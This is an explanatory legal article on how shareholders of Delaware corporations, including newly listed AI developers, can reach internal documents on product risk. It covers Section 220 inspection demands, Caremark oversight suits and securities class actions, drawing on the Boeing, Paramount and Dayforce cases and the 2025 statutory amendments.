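# Shareholder Inspection Demands, Oversight Suits and Securities Suits as Routes to Internal Documents on AI Risk

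## How shareholders can obtain a company's internal documents

Shareholders of an American corporation ordinarily see only what the company publishes, not its board minutes, risk reports or managers' emails. They have three legal routes to these documents. The first is a written demand to inspect the corporation's books and records, which for companies incorporated in Delaware is made under Section 220 of that state's corporate statute. The second is a lawsuit alleging that the directors failed in their duty to oversee the business, and the third is a lawsuit alleging that the company misled investors.

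These routes now matter for artificial intelligence because AI developers have begun to sell shares to the public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The developer xAI merged with SpaceX in February, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and SpaceX went public in June. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes large purchases of Anthropic stock by Google and Broadcom. Shareholders of such companies might be able to find out what the directors know about the dangers of the AI systems they build or pay for.

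### Who runs a corporation, and what they owe it

Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages a corporation's business or directs the people who do. Shareholders elect the directors and, with some exceptions, can remove them by majority vote. Officers, such as the chief executive and the general counsel, run the company day to day.

A board can delegate a great deal. In August 2011 Boeing's board approved the development of the 737 MAX airliner and left its final specifications, construction and delivery to the chief executive, who did not have to come back for approval. The account comes from Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, an opinion of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, which sits without a jury. (Zurn, the judge, drew the facts from the shareholders' complaint, as judges do at that stage of a case.)

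Delegating this much leaves shareholders short of information, and *Ask a MoFo*, a guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, presents inspection rights as the remedy. The older justification treats managers as the shareholders' agents. In a 1995 decision quoted in Faegre Drinker's *What To Do When Your Company Receives a Stockholder Demand* (2022), the Delaware Supreme Court described the shareholder as "entitled to know how his agents were conducting the affairs of the corporation".

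Directors look after what belongs to others, so they owe the corporation and its shareholders two fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation's benefit, and it covers more than self-dealing. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, loyalty also bars directors from having the corporation break the law for profit, and it requires them to make good-faith efforts to see that the corporation has compliance policies and that senior managers follow them.

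Directors face a much greater risk of paying damages for breaching the duty of loyalty than for breaching the duty of care. Delaware judges hold directors liable for carelessness only if it amounts to gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful person in that position would do. A corporation may put a clause in its charter that frees directors from paying damages even for gross negligence, but the clause cannot cover disloyalty. Judges also apply the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors without a conflict of interest acted carefully and in good faith, however badly the decision turned out. A shareholder who can show only that a board was careless about a danger will therefore rarely recover money from its members. The shareholder has to show bad faith, which depends on what the directors knew, so suits over corporate disasters often become arguments about board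 papers.

### State law and federal law

Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated, even if its headquarters are elsewhere, to relations among the corporation, its directors and its shareholders. That law governs both these duties and inspection. Delaware is the most common state of incorporation for large companies, including many with offices in California.

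In December 2019 Grove, a shareholder and former employee of the e-cigarette maker Juul Labs, demanded records under a California statute that covers any corporation with its principal executive office in that state. Juul replied that it was a Delaware corporation, and the Delaware Court of Chancery held that Delaware law applied. The judge reasoned that inspection rights are "a core matter of internal corporate affairs", as quoted in Orrick's *Delaware Chancery Court Rules on Inspection Rights to Books and Records* (2020). He relied on Delaware precedent and on constitutional principles from the United States Supreme Court, according to Business Law Today's *Delaware versus California and Choice of Law*. A California court had meanwhile halted Grove's suit there because Grove had signed an agreement that gave Delaware courts exclusive jurisdiction, according to Justia's summary. A shareholder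 of a San Francisco AI company with a Delaware charter should expect Delaware law to govern a demand for records too.

Federal law governs what a company tells investors. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 forbids misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, and in the documents boards use to ask for shareholders' votes. Suits under the Act go to federal court, regardless of where the company is chartered. Pension funds suing over a Boeing accident in January 2024 brought oversight and securities claims together in a federal court in Virginia, but the judge dismissed the oversight claims and named the Court of Chancery as the more appropriate venue (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

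### How a lawsuit reaches documents

When directors' failures harm the corporation, the claim belongs to the corporation. A shareholder can pursue it only through a derivative suit, which is a suit on the corporation's behalf, usually against its own directors or officers. Any recovery goes to the corporation. The shareholders who sued over the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 settled for $237.5 million, which went to Boeing.

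A board normally decides whether its corporation sues anyone, so the shareholder must either ask the board to sue or establish demand futility, meaning that the board could not decide the matter impartially. In both Boeing cases, the plaintiffs argued that demand was futile because most of the directors would themselves face a substantial likelihood of liability.

A class action addresses a different kind of loss, which investors suffer individually when they buy shares at a price inflated by false statements. One or a few of them sue on behalf of the whole group, and the group shares any money they win.

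Both kinds of suit pass through the same early stages. The defendants usually file a motion to dismiss, arguing that the complaint states no valid claim even if every fact in it is true. If the complaint survives, the case moves to discovery, in which each side can compel the other to produce documents and testimony. Discovery is much more powerful than an inspection demand, since it extends to emails, drafts and the sworn answers of employees. But to survive the motion to dismiss, the plaintiff needs specific facts about events inside the company, and has to find them without discovery.

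### The three routes compared

Inspection eases that difficulty, so it usually comes first. Under Section 220 of the Delaware Code, any shareholder may demand to inspect books and records. *Books and Records*, an article by the plaintiffs' law firm Grant & Eisenhofer, explains that it doesn't matter how many shares the person holds or for how long, so anyone who buys one share of a listed company has standing to make a demand. The demand must be in writing and under oath, and it must state a proper purpose, meaning one related to the person's interest as a shareholder. A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing must also offer a credible basis for suspecting it.

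An inspection demand mostly yields formal board materials: minutes, resolutions, and the papers directors received in connection with their decisions. The company has five business days to reply. If it refuses or doesn't reply, the shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery for an order, even if no one has yet sued over the suspected wrongdoing.

The Delaware Supreme Court has repeatedly urged shareholders to inspect a company's records before they sue, Faegre Drinker notes. Holmes, Crough and colleagues write in *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* that the court apparently hoped a limited look at the facts would let shareholders judge whether a suit was worth bringing. Lawyers took the advice, and Perkins Coie's *Delaware Significantly Narrows Scope of Stockholder Inspection of Corporate Books and Records* (2025) describes a sophisticated plaintiffs' bar that regularly uses inspection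 to gather evidence against directors and officers. As early as 2020, the legal scholar Roy Shapira ranked the growth of inspection rights among the most important recent developments in Delaware corporate law, in an abstract in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Section 220* collection.

The oversight suit is a derivative suit built on a Caremark claim, named after a 1996 Delaware case. The plaintiff alleges that directors or officers acted in bad faith by failing to set up a system of oversight or by ignoring the information it produced. Few such claims succeed. Even Zurn, who let the 737 MAX suit go forward in 2021, called the plaintiffs' task "extremely difficult". *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) reviews the dismissal of the later Boeing suit and notes that plaintiffs keep bringing these claims with records obtained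 under Section 220, and that bad faith remains hard to plead even after a widely publicized event.

Securities suits are open to a different group, the people who traded the shares while misleading statements affected the price. They must identify a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors and plead scienter, an intent to deceive or severe recklessness. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 (PSLRA) raised the standard for these complaints and halts discovery until a complaint survives a motion to dismiss. This route does not depend on the board as the other two do. An executive who assured the market that a product was safe while holding contrary reports may expose the company to liability even if no director saw them. However, it is much harder to sue over silence about a danger than over a false assurance.

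| Route | Who may use it | What must be shown first | Documents it yields | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 220 demand | Any current shareholder of a Delaware corporation | A proper purpose and, for suspected wrongdoing, a credible basis | Formal board materials; emails only exceptionally | Before any suit; the company has five business days to reply |
| Oversight suit (Caremark claim) | A shareholder, on the corporation's behalf | Specific facts showing demand futility and directors' bad faith | Emails, internal reports and testimony, through discovery | Normally after the complaint survives a motion to dismiss |
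| Securities-fraud class action | Investors who traded while the statements misled the market | A misleading statement, scienter and a resulting loss | Emails, internal reports and testimony about the subject of the statements | After the complaint survives a motion to dismiss, when the PSLRA's halt ends |

Shareholders used all three routes after a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet in January 2024. Workers had removed four bolts during a repair at the factory and never put them back. Public pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma obtained board records under Section 220 and cited many of them in an oversight complaint. Zurn dismissed the suit in August 2026, before any discovery on the oversight claims. She read the same records as evidence of an attentive board, which discussed airplane safety at every meeting and had a safety committee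 that met at least twenty-three times between January 2022 and July 2024.

The securities class action had the opposite result. Boeing shareholders filed it in the Virginia federal court in May 2024, the judge refused to dismiss it that September, and it was still pending when Zurn ruled. The two results are compatible because a company can have a diligent board and still make misleading statements. Zurn had to decide whether the complaint supported an inference of bad faith by the directors, while the federal judge had to decide whether shareholders had adequately alleged that Boeing misled investors.

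### What the board knew, and what only the staff knew

Directors can cancel a product, order more tests or replace a chief executive. Evidence of what information reached them shows whether the people who could have stopped a project had been told it was dangerous. If the minutes record a specific warning and no response followed, the directors may have consciously ignored a red flag. If they did respond, Delaware judges will generally not second-guess the response, even if it failed.

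A gap in the records can also count as evidence. Before the 737 MAX crashes, no Boeing board committee was specifically responsible for airplane safety, and the board did not regularly discuss it at meetings. Weil (2021), a law firm's commentary on the decision, highlights the court's reasoning that if the documents Boeing produced contained nothing to clear the directors, one could reasonably infer that no such evidence existed. A company therefore cannot easily rebut damaging minutes by claiming that the board discussed safety without recording it.

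Much of what a company's employees know never reaches its board. In the summer of 2018, a longtime manager and engineer at the 737 MAX plant wrote to the head of the programme that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". Other employees raised similar concerns. Zurn recounted that some of these complaints reached senior management but none reached the board. Boeing's main internal channel for safety reports, the Safety Review Board, sat below the most senior officers and had no link to the directors. A shareholder who inspected only the board's papers would not have found these complaints.

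Shareholders can obtain such messages through discovery, but only in the minority of oversight suits that survive a motion to dismiss, or in a securities suit whose subject happens to cover them. If every suit fails early, what the staff knew stays with them unless a regulator, a prosecutor or a whistleblower reveals it. In the 737 MAX case, official investigations had already revealed much about what went wrong with the aircraft, so the plaintiffs could compare the board's records with those findings. At an AI developer, a safety team might report an alarming test result to its manager, who does not pass it on. The board's minutes would not mention the result, and a shareholder would notice the omission only if they already knew the result existed.

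## What a shareholder must show before inspecting records

Delaware law has strict rules for the letter a shareholder sends to demand inspection. It must go to the corporation's registered office in Delaware or to its principal place of business. Most investors hold their shares through a broker, so they must also state under oath that they own shares, attach documents that prove it, and swear that the copies are true. A signed statement under penalty of perjury counts as an oath. If a lawyer sends the letter, it must include a power of attorney. These rules are in the current text of Section 220, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full.

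A corporation cannot use its charter to abolish shareholders' right to inspect records, but the law firm Goodwin points out that Delaware limited liability companies can restrict inspection in their operating agreements.

### What the letter must say, and what happens next

The Delaware legislature amended Section 220 in March 2025, and the changes apply to demands made after February 17, 2025. A shareholder must now act in good faith and for a proper purpose, describe the purpose and the records with "reasonable particularity", and ask only for records "specifically related" to that purpose. Proper purposes include investigating wrongdoing and valuing one's shares. According to Goodwin, judges have rejected purposes such as curiosity, disagreement with a board's decision, and harassing a company into buying the shareholder out.

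The Court of Chancery explained "reasonable particularity" in *Moran v. Unation* in December 2025. According to Faegre Drinker's *The Corporate Guide*, a demand meets the requirement if it shows how the records would serve the stated purpose without allowing an overly intrusive search. A request for the minutes of meetings at which directors discussed one named product, over a stated period, has a much better chance than a request for everything a company holds about safety, which would probably fail.

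A shareholder must give the company five business days to answer a demand before suing, unless the company refuses sooner. Judges enforce this wait strictly. In November 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a ruling against FloSports shareholders who had sent a third demand and tried to add it to their lawsuit before the five days were up. Chief Justice Collins Seitz and Justice Karen Valihura describe that case in their dissent in *Paramount Global v. State of Rhode Island Office of the General Treasurer* (2026).

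If the dispute reaches the Court of Chancery, the shareholder must prove that they hold shares, that the demand took the right form, and that its purpose is proper. A company that ignores the lawsuit is likely to lose it. In a recent case published by Delaware Courts and decided under the amended statute, the company failed to participate in good faith, so the court took the shareholder's factual allegations as true and awarded him nearly all the records he wanted.

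The trial is a summary proceeding, meaning a short one on a narrow question. Judges don't let shareholders use pre-trial discovery to get the records in dispute. In the Paramount case, the parties agreed to a trial on paper, with seventy-seven exhibits. A magistrate, who ranks below the court's vice chancellors, held it twelve weeks after the shareholder sued and issued a report nine days later. But the losing side can ask a vice chancellor to consider the whole matter afresh, and can sometimes appeal after that. The Paramount shareholder sent its demand in April 2024 and was still defending its right to inspect in the Delaware Supreme Court in November 2025.

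### Evidence of possible wrongdoing

Delaware judges still take their account of the credible-basis test from Holland's opinion in *Seinfeld v. Verizon Communications, Inc* (2006).

Frank Seinfeld owned about 3,884 Verizon shares and believed that the company had overpaid its three highest officers. He calculated that they had received $205 million over three years and alleged that all three were doing the same job. But at his deposition he admitted that the executives did not duplicate each other's work, that he had no factual basis for saying they hadn't earned the money, and that his total might be wrong. The Court of Chancery refused to let him inspect the company's records, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed.

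Seinfeld lost, but he made a serious argument on appeal. He argued that Delaware's judges tell shareholders to inspect records before they sue, then require evidence before allowing the inspection, when a shareholder who already had evidence would simply sue. "Unless there is a whistle blower, or a video cassette", he added in his brief, a member of the public has only suspicions. The justices ordered extra briefs on whether a lower standard would work, and decided that none would. Holland thought the credible-basis test was already the lowest possible burden of proof, and that anything lower would allow inspection on mere suspicion.

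The test is easier to pass than its wording suggests. A shareholder must persuade the judge that there is more likely than not (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard) a credible basis for inferring *possible* wrongdoing. The shareholder can pass even if no wrongdoing turns out to have happened. Documents, testimony and logic can all help establish the credible basis. Holland cited more than a dozen shareholders who had passed. One relied on restated accounts and a federal criminal case, another on an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a third on press releases that contradicted each other.

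He also repeated Verizon's count, in which Seinfeld's demand was only the second since the mid-1990s that a court had found entirely without a credible basis. The count is less reassuring than it sounds because it covers only demands that reached a judge, and so omits shareholders who had a suspicion but lacked evidence and never sent a demand.

For some years the Court of Chancery also required the suspected wrongdoing to be actionable, meaning that someone could bring a valid lawsuit over it. The court applied this rule in 2015 when it refused a transit authority's demand to inspect the drug company AbbVie's records, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the refusal in 2016, according to Fox Rothschild's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Chancery's Denial of Books and Records Demand*. Because directors rarely owe damages for carelessness, the rule let companies argue at the inspection stage,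 before the shareholder had seen any documents, that the eventual lawsuit would fail.

The Delaware Supreme Court loosened the condition in 2020, in a case about the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen. A Pennsylvania county's pension fund and a Teamsters health plan had asked for records to investigate possible mismanagement and breaches of duty. The company objected that they had not said what they would do with the records. The court held that they did not have to, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms AmerisourceBergen Ruling that Company Must Produce Documents* (2021). According to Justia's summary of *Amerisourcebergen Corp v. Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund*, the court also held that a shareholder need not always show that the suspected wrong is actionable, though a judge may still consider this when deciding whether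 the stated purpose is genuine.

This matters for safety because directors who handled a danger badly but in good faith may not owe damages, yet shareholders can still have reason to find out what happened. They can take what they learn to the directors, propose a resolution at the annual meeting or campaign to replace the board.

### The Paramount decision on later events and unnamed sources

The Delaware Supreme Court most recently ruled on the test in March 2026, in a case involving the media company Paramount. Shari Redstone controlled Paramount through National Amusements, which held most of Paramount's voting shares and was short of cash. From December 2023, newspapers reported, mostly citing unnamed sources, that she was discussing a sale. Some reports suggested that she was steering buyers towards National Amusements and away from Paramount as a whole, so that she would be paid a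 premium and the other shareholders would not. In early April 2024, *Variety* reported that a committee of Paramount's board had declined to consider a $27 billion offer for the entire company.

Rhode Island's public pension fund, which held non-voting shares, sent its demand on April 5. Paramount replied that nobody could have taken an opportunity from the company because there was no agreement to sell it yet. The fund sued on April 30. By then the company had confirmed that four directors were leaving and had removed its chief executive, and in July it announced a merger with the film company Skydance. The magistrate refused to consider anything that came out after April 5 and found no credible basis to suspect wrongdoing, but Vice Chancellor Travis Laster considered all the later evidence and found that there was a credible basis.

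The Supreme Court upheld Laster by three votes to two. Traynor kept the general rule that a shareholder is limited to the evidence identified in the demand and the information available at the time. But in "exceptional circumstances" a judge may also consider later evidence if it is material to the question and does not prejudice the company. He reasoned that nothing in the statute forbids this, and that a flat ban would force a shareholder with important new evidence to write a new demand, await a new refusal and file a new complaint. Paramount had suffered no prejudice, because the evidence concerned its own conduct and it had offered later evidence too. The majority did not define exceptional circumstances, and Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Signals Flexibility in Section 220 Actions* (2026) interprets the omission as deliberate.

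Seitz and Valihura, the dissenters, wanted a flat ban on evidence that arose after the demand. They feared that shareholders would rush to court with thin demands and hope to find support before trial. They also thought that arguments over which events were "material" would complicate a proceeding that is supposed to be quick. Their best point was that one could argue persuasively that the lawsuit over the first demand had been a waste, because Rhode Island sent a second demand in October 2024, after the merger was announced, and Paramount worked with it and other shareholders to provide records.

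The five justices agreed that a judge may rely on press reports that cite unnamed sources if the reporting is reliable enough. Laster had reviewed forty-seven articles and considered how specific they were, how reputable the newspapers and reporters were, and whether Paramount's own filings later confirmed them. Traynor said he would have been uneasy with a rule that a reputable newspaper is enough by itself, and he accepted that another judge could reasonably have found the same articles too weak.

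A second Paramount case soon showed that news reporting can support an inspection demand. In June 2026 a magistrate treated a *New York Times* article as admissible evidence and ordered the company to hand over informal board materials about the sudden departure of three directors during the negotiations. He had found that the formal minutes described the events inaccurately, according to InvestmentNews' *Chicago pension funds win Delaware order over Paramount-Skydance merger files* (2026).

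The old version of Section 220 governed both cases. Rosenello and Brown argue in *Hindsight Is 20/20?* (2026) that the holding on later evidence will probably survive the 2025 amendments, because these mainly narrowed the range of documents a shareholder can inspect and left the credible-basis test largely alone. They are less sure that a shareholder would now obtain the informal materials.

### Why inspection usually follows a disaster

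Although the test is easy to pass, shareholders mostly don't use it for safety concerns before harm occurs, because the evidence that satisfies judges tends to emerge afterward. A crash or recall brings in investigators who can compel testimony, and shareholders then cite the investigators' findings. Subpoenas, consent decrees and criminal charges usually come later still.

AmerisourceBergen is a typical case. In 2007 the Drug Enforcement Administration suspended the licence of the company's Orlando distribution centre because it had no system to flag pharmacies that ordered suspicious quantities of opioids. Government investigations and lawsuits followed. H2O's *AmerisourceBergen Corporation v. Lebanon County Employees’ Retirement Fund* reports that the company had spent more than $1 billion on opioid-related legal matters by the time of the inspection case. The pension fund easily showed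 a credible basis, but the records came too late to help people who were already addicted very much.

The Delaware Supreme Court has allowed access somewhat earlier. In July 2025 it let an Amazon shareholder inspect records about alleged anticompetitive conduct before any court had decided whether Amazon had broken the law. Holmes and colleagues explain that it was enough for lawsuits or investigations to have progressed beyond untested allegations. One of them, a Federal Trade Commission complaint, had survived a motion to dismiss. The shareholder still depended on a regulator that had already investigated and sued.

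General warnings count for much less. In 2013 a Walmart shareholder relied on remarks by two members of Congress about "issues" in the company's management, and on boilerplate in a securities filing about the misconduct that can arise in international business. Listed companies publish pages of such boilerplate every year. According to Traynor, the judge thought the shareholder's evidence too weak even to justify discovery in the inspection case.

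Judges defend the evidence requirement mainly on cost grounds. Holland quoted the legal scholar Fred McChesney, who argued that at some point more information costs more than it is worth, and that shareholders themselves would not want the company to produce it. This worry is reasonable when anyone with a single share can send a demand. The requirement also protects the directors' authority to run the business. A shareholder's belief that an AI developer should test its models for another six months is a disagreement with the board, not evidence of wrongdoing.

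The weakness of this defence is that the right to inspect works worst when information could still prevent harm. Shareholders in a company that took the same risks as its rival but was luckier have less evidence to cite. Holland also framed the balance in terms of shareholder value, which makes sense for a dispute about executive pay, where shareholders bear the loss. But if the danger is to passengers, patients or the general public, most of the benefit of early inspection goes to people his calculation leaves out.

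### Demands made before the loss

Some demands succeed without a disaster. Several of the cases in Holland's list concerned excessive pay, self-dealing or odd expenses. An attentive shareholder can find such wrongs in accounts and public filings, but would not find an ignored engineering report there.

Paramount comes closest to a demand granted in time on press reports alone. Rhode Island wrote its letter while the negotiations were still going on, and Laster found in its favour in January 2025. But he left the scope of the inspection for later, Paramount appealed, and the merger closed in August 2025, more than seven months before the Supreme Court ruled. Rhode Island was probably also helped by the fact that a contested sale involves rival bidders and their advisers, many of whom have reasons to talk to journalists. If only one team inside a company knows about a hazard, there may be nobody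 with similar reasons to talk.

A whistleblower could fill that gap, since the test admits testimony and documents of any origin. Yet Holland's long list includes no successful demand described as resting on a whistleblower's account. The letter a plant manager sent to the head of Boeing's 737 MAX programme in the summer of 2018 shows both the promise and the limits of such evidence. If a newspaper had obtained it at once, a shareholder might have had a credible basis to investigate. But the first of the two crashes came that October. With five business days for the company to answer and twelve weeks to trial, even a demand that moved as fast as the first stage of the Paramount case would probably have come too late.

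Shareholders who write early also risk looking like campaigners. In *Simeone v. The Walt Disney Company* (2023), the Court of Chancery denied a shareholder records about Disney's public opposition to a Florida law on classroom teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity. The judge found that the demand served his lawyers' purpose rather than his own, and that a board's choice to take a public position was a business decision, even if it proved costly. She did not hold that political views disqualify a shareholder. But a company can question a shareholder under oath about who wrote the demand and what it is based on, as happened to Seinfeld. An advocacy group that recruits someone with one share to sign its letter should expect those questions.

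## Which records must be produced since Delaware's 2025 amendments

Before 2025, Section 220 did not define "books and records" (Mayer Brown, 2025), and once a shareholder had proved a credible basis, judges decided case by case which documents the company had to hand over. They allowed inspection of records that were "necessary and essential" to the shareholder's purpose, meaning records that addressed the crux of that purpose and contained information the shareholder could not get elsewhere. *Robert F. Moran v. UNATION, Inc* (Wright, 2025) quotes the Delaware Supreme Court's instruction to trial judges to grant everything "essential" but stop at what is "sufficient".

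Minutes and board papers were usually sufficient. The best-known exception is *KT4 Partners v. Palantir* (2019), in which the Delaware Supreme Court ordered the software company Palantir to produce emails because the company had conducted the relevant business informally. Perkins Coie (2025) explains that, after that case, shareholders could inspect emails if the board documents and other records were not enough for their purpose. Companies that kept proper minutes could also be ordered to produce informal records. Mitchell (2026), in *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc*, cites a 2022 decision that approved an order for informal materials from the chip designer Nvidia because its formal board materials did not address the subject of the demand.

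### The nine categories

Companies had been announcing plans to move their legal home when Delaware legislators filed Senate Bill 21 on February 17, 2025. Delaware Senate Democrats' *Bipartisan Legislation Filed to Promote Clarity and Balance in Delaware's Corporate Laws* (2025) presents the bill as a response to worries about legal certainty. The governor signed it on March 25, but the old rules still govern demands made on or before February 17, under Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025). They therefore apply to a demand that a shareholder served on Summit Materials in January 2025, even though the Delaware Court of Chancery decided *Michael O'Neill v. Summit Materials, Inc* (2025) eleven months later.

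In the current text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, "books and records" means nine kinds of document:

| Record | Period | Can a judge order a substitute if the company has none? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | No fixed limit | No |
| Bylaws | Those in effect | No |
| Minutes of shareholders' meetings and signed shareholder consents | Three years before the demand | Yes |
| Communications to shareholders generally | Three years before the demand | No |
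| Minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of board and committee actions | No fixed limit | Yes |
| Materials provided to the board or a committee in connection with actions taken | No fixed limit | No |
| Annual financial statements | Three years before the demand | Yes |
| Agreements that give particular shareholders certain control rights | No fixed limit | No |
| Directors' and officers' independence questionnaires | No fixed limit | Yes, at listed companies |

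The list of records that a company must produce contains little of use to someone looking for warnings about a product, apart from the board's minutes and papers. It does not include emails or texts between directors, officers and managers. The Court of Chancery may order only the listed records, with two exceptions described in Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025). It may order substitutes for certain missing records, and additional records for which the shareholder proves a compelling need.

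The amendments set no fixed time limit on board minutes and papers, which could help a shareholder investigate a hazard that developed over many years. Judges still narrow the period to fit the facts. In *Moran*, Wright allowed three years of board records because the alleged secrecy had begun in about 2023.

A company may redact any part of a record that is not specifically related to the shareholder's purpose. Board packs typically also cover subjects such as finance, hiring and lawsuits, so a shareholder investigating safety might receive only a few readable pages from each. The company initially decides what to redact. It may also restrict how the shareholder uses the records, and require the shareholder to agree that the records count as part of any complaint based on them.

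A shareholder's inspection right extends to a subsidiary's books and records if the parent company has them or could obtain them through its control, unless inspection would breach a contract with an outsider or the subsidiary could lawfully refuse its parent. Directors have much wider access. They may also examine "other corporate records" for any purpose reasonably related to their position as directors, so a director could ask for the emails that a shareholder cannot get.

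### Board papers and "actions taken"

A company must produce the minutes of "any meeting" of the board, but it must produce materials given to directors only if they received them "in connection with actions taken" by the board or a committee. Read literally, these rules let a shareholder see the minutes of a meeting at which the directors took no action, but not the slides they were shown.

Suppose that the head of safety at an AI developer gives the board a thirty-page briefing on a model's dangerous behaviour, and the directors move on to the next item without acting on it. The minutes might contain one line about it. On the literal reading, the briefing is not on the list, though it would be if the directors had voted to delay the model's release. This is a poor result for an investigation of oversight, because a warning that the board did nothing about is some of the best evidence a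 shareholder could find.

The shareholder could reply that "in connection with" is a loose phrase. If the board later approved the model's release, the briefing was arguably connected with that decision, even if months had passed. The shareholder would find it harder to argue that doing nothing is an action, because Wright repeats the rule that judges should avoid treating statutory words as surplus, and "actions taken" would mean very little if it included inaction.

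No ruling discussed here decides this question, and two by Magistrate Mitchell support different answers. In *Dayforce*, shareholders wanted plans and forecasts that the board had reviewed at four meetings between October 2024 and May 2025, before the company agreed to a takeover in August. Mitchell ordered Dayforce to produce them, but under the exception for additional records, which carries a heavier burden of proof. The exception would have been unnecessary if the list included everything the directors reviewed on the way to a decision.

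Eight days later, in *Thomas Keesling v. World Class Health, Inc*, Mitchell (2026) seems to have taken a broader view. A shareholder asked about an acquisition that the healthcare company had proposed but, as far as the evidence showed, never formally approved. Mitchell still placed any papers about the acquisition that were presented to the company's sole director within the listed categories. But the summary at the end of the ruling again tied the papers to "actions", and neither side seems to have argued about the word.

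A company could therefore label a briefing "for information only" and defend withholding it from shareholders in good faith. Until a judge rules on the phrase, a shareholder should ask for the minutes of every meeting at which the hazard came up and connect each briefing to a decision, such as a product approval, a budget or a change to the safety policy.

### Substitutes and additional records

*Moran* contains detailed definitions for both exceptions. Robert Moran was the largest outside shareholder of Unation, a Florida company that runs a platform for finding local events, and its chief executive from 2021 until he resigned in April 2025. He alleged that the chairman had withheld detailed financial statements from him while he was running the company, and that Unation had sold new shares for $3 after he had paid $6. In May 2025 he demanded twelve categories of records. The company refused,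 and then never properly defended the lawsuit, so his allegations went unchallenged. (Its chairman tried to file a response himself, but a corporation can appear in that court only through a lawyer.)

If a company has no minutes, shareholder consents or annual financial statements, a judge may order it to produce their "functional equivalent", but only as far as the shareholder's purpose requires. The same applies to independence questionnaires at listed companies. Wright defined a functional equivalent as one or more documents that convey substantially the same information as the missing record and would let a reasonable reader reach substantially the same conclusions. Unation's tax returns, share ownership tables and valuation papers together met this definition for financial statements, but not for minutes. A director's notes of a meeting would probably qualify as the equivalent of missing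 minutes. An engineer's email about a defect probably would not, because it would not show what the board heard or decided.

This exception applies only when a record is missing, so a company with uninformative minutes is better protected than a company with none. It also doesn't cover board papers. If the directors of an AI company heard about a danger in an unrecorded conversation, a judge could order the company to produce a substitute for the missing minutes, but not for missing board slides.

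To get anything else, the shareholder must show a "compelling need" and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that "specific records" are necessary and essential. The legislature did not define these terms. For compelling need, Wright borrowed the test Delaware judges use when one side in a lawsuit seeks the opposing lawyers' notes of their own opinions. The record must be pivotal to the shareholder's purpose, and the shareholder must be unable to get the information from the listed records or another source. Clear and convincing evidence makes a claim highly probable and "free from serious doubt". Wright suspected that any shareholder who met that standard would also have shown a compelling need.

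Under the credible-basis test, a shareholder needs little evidence to start an investigation, but to obtain an email they have never read, they need much stronger evidence that it is important.

Wright eased this burden in one respect by reading "specific records" to allow a clear description of a group of records. He rejected a reading that would require shareholders to identify individual documents by author, recipients, date and subject line, because they would need extensive discovery just to learn what existed, in a proceeding that is supposed to be quick. He also pointed to earlier decisions that let shareholders ask what kinds of records a company keeps and who has them. A shareholder might use such questions to establish that a safety team sends written reports to a named executive every month, and then ask for those reports.

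### The first rulings

The Court of Chancery had already applied the amended statute before it issued *Moran* on December 22, 2025, although A&O Shearman's *Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* calls *Moran* the first decision on it. On December 9, a senior magistrate, Selena Molina, ruled from the bench against a shareholder of GenScript Corporation. She held that the company had already produced everything on the list and that he had not proved a compelling need for more. In her written order of the following February, Delaware Court of Chancery's *Yingjun (Forest) Mu v. GenScript Corporation* (2026), she also rejected his renewed request for bank statements, invoices and records of transactions with related parties.

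Another magistrate issued the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Peter J. Trematerra v. The Affinity Project, Inc* (2025) on the same day as *Moran*. The shareholder in *Trematerra* wanted to value his shares. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026) reports that the magistrate specified additional records for the company to produce under the compelling-need exception.

*Dayforce* better shows how the statute works when a large company resists an investigation of its directors. Private equity funds run by Thoma Bravo had agreed to buy Dayforce, which makes payroll and personnel software, for about $12.3 billion. The document asking shareholders to approve the sale said that no executive had discussed a future job with the buyer before the signing. But the day after the announcement, David Ossip, the founder and chief executive, posted that "This will continue to be fun!!",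 and he told the press that he was not leaving. Three shareholders demanded records. Dayforce gave them fifty-four documents, including formal board materials, and said its production was complete.

Mitchell easily found a credible basis to investigate. The shareholders also asked for informal communications about Ossip's role, relying on *Palantir* and later cases. Mitchell held that those cases may still illustrate when informal materials are appropriate but do not replace the new burden of proof. The formal papers might not show when or how Ossip's role was settled, but the shareholders had not proved that informal messages were the only meaningful source of that information.

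They also asked for emails and notes to fill gaps in the minutes. The sale document described discussions in closed sessions of the board, while the minutes recorded only that the sessions took place. Mitchell refused this request as well, because a missing set of minutes did not prove that other records of the session existed or were essential. Before the amendments, shareholders had obtained informal materials on similar facts. The *Dayforce* plaintiffs cited a January 2025 case about the food company Whole Earth Brands. The company's account of its merger described deliberations at numerous meetings that did not appear in the minutes, and the court ordered informal materials from directors and officers.

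In *Albert Richards v. CNI Holdings, Inc*, decided a week after *Dayforce*, Mitchell (2026) allowed a shareholder of a private company to see up-to-date financial information, but refused to consider fifteen categories of records that the shareholder had listed about two weeks before trial. The company also had to pay some of the shareholder's legal fees because it had twice promised him its bylaws and never sent them.

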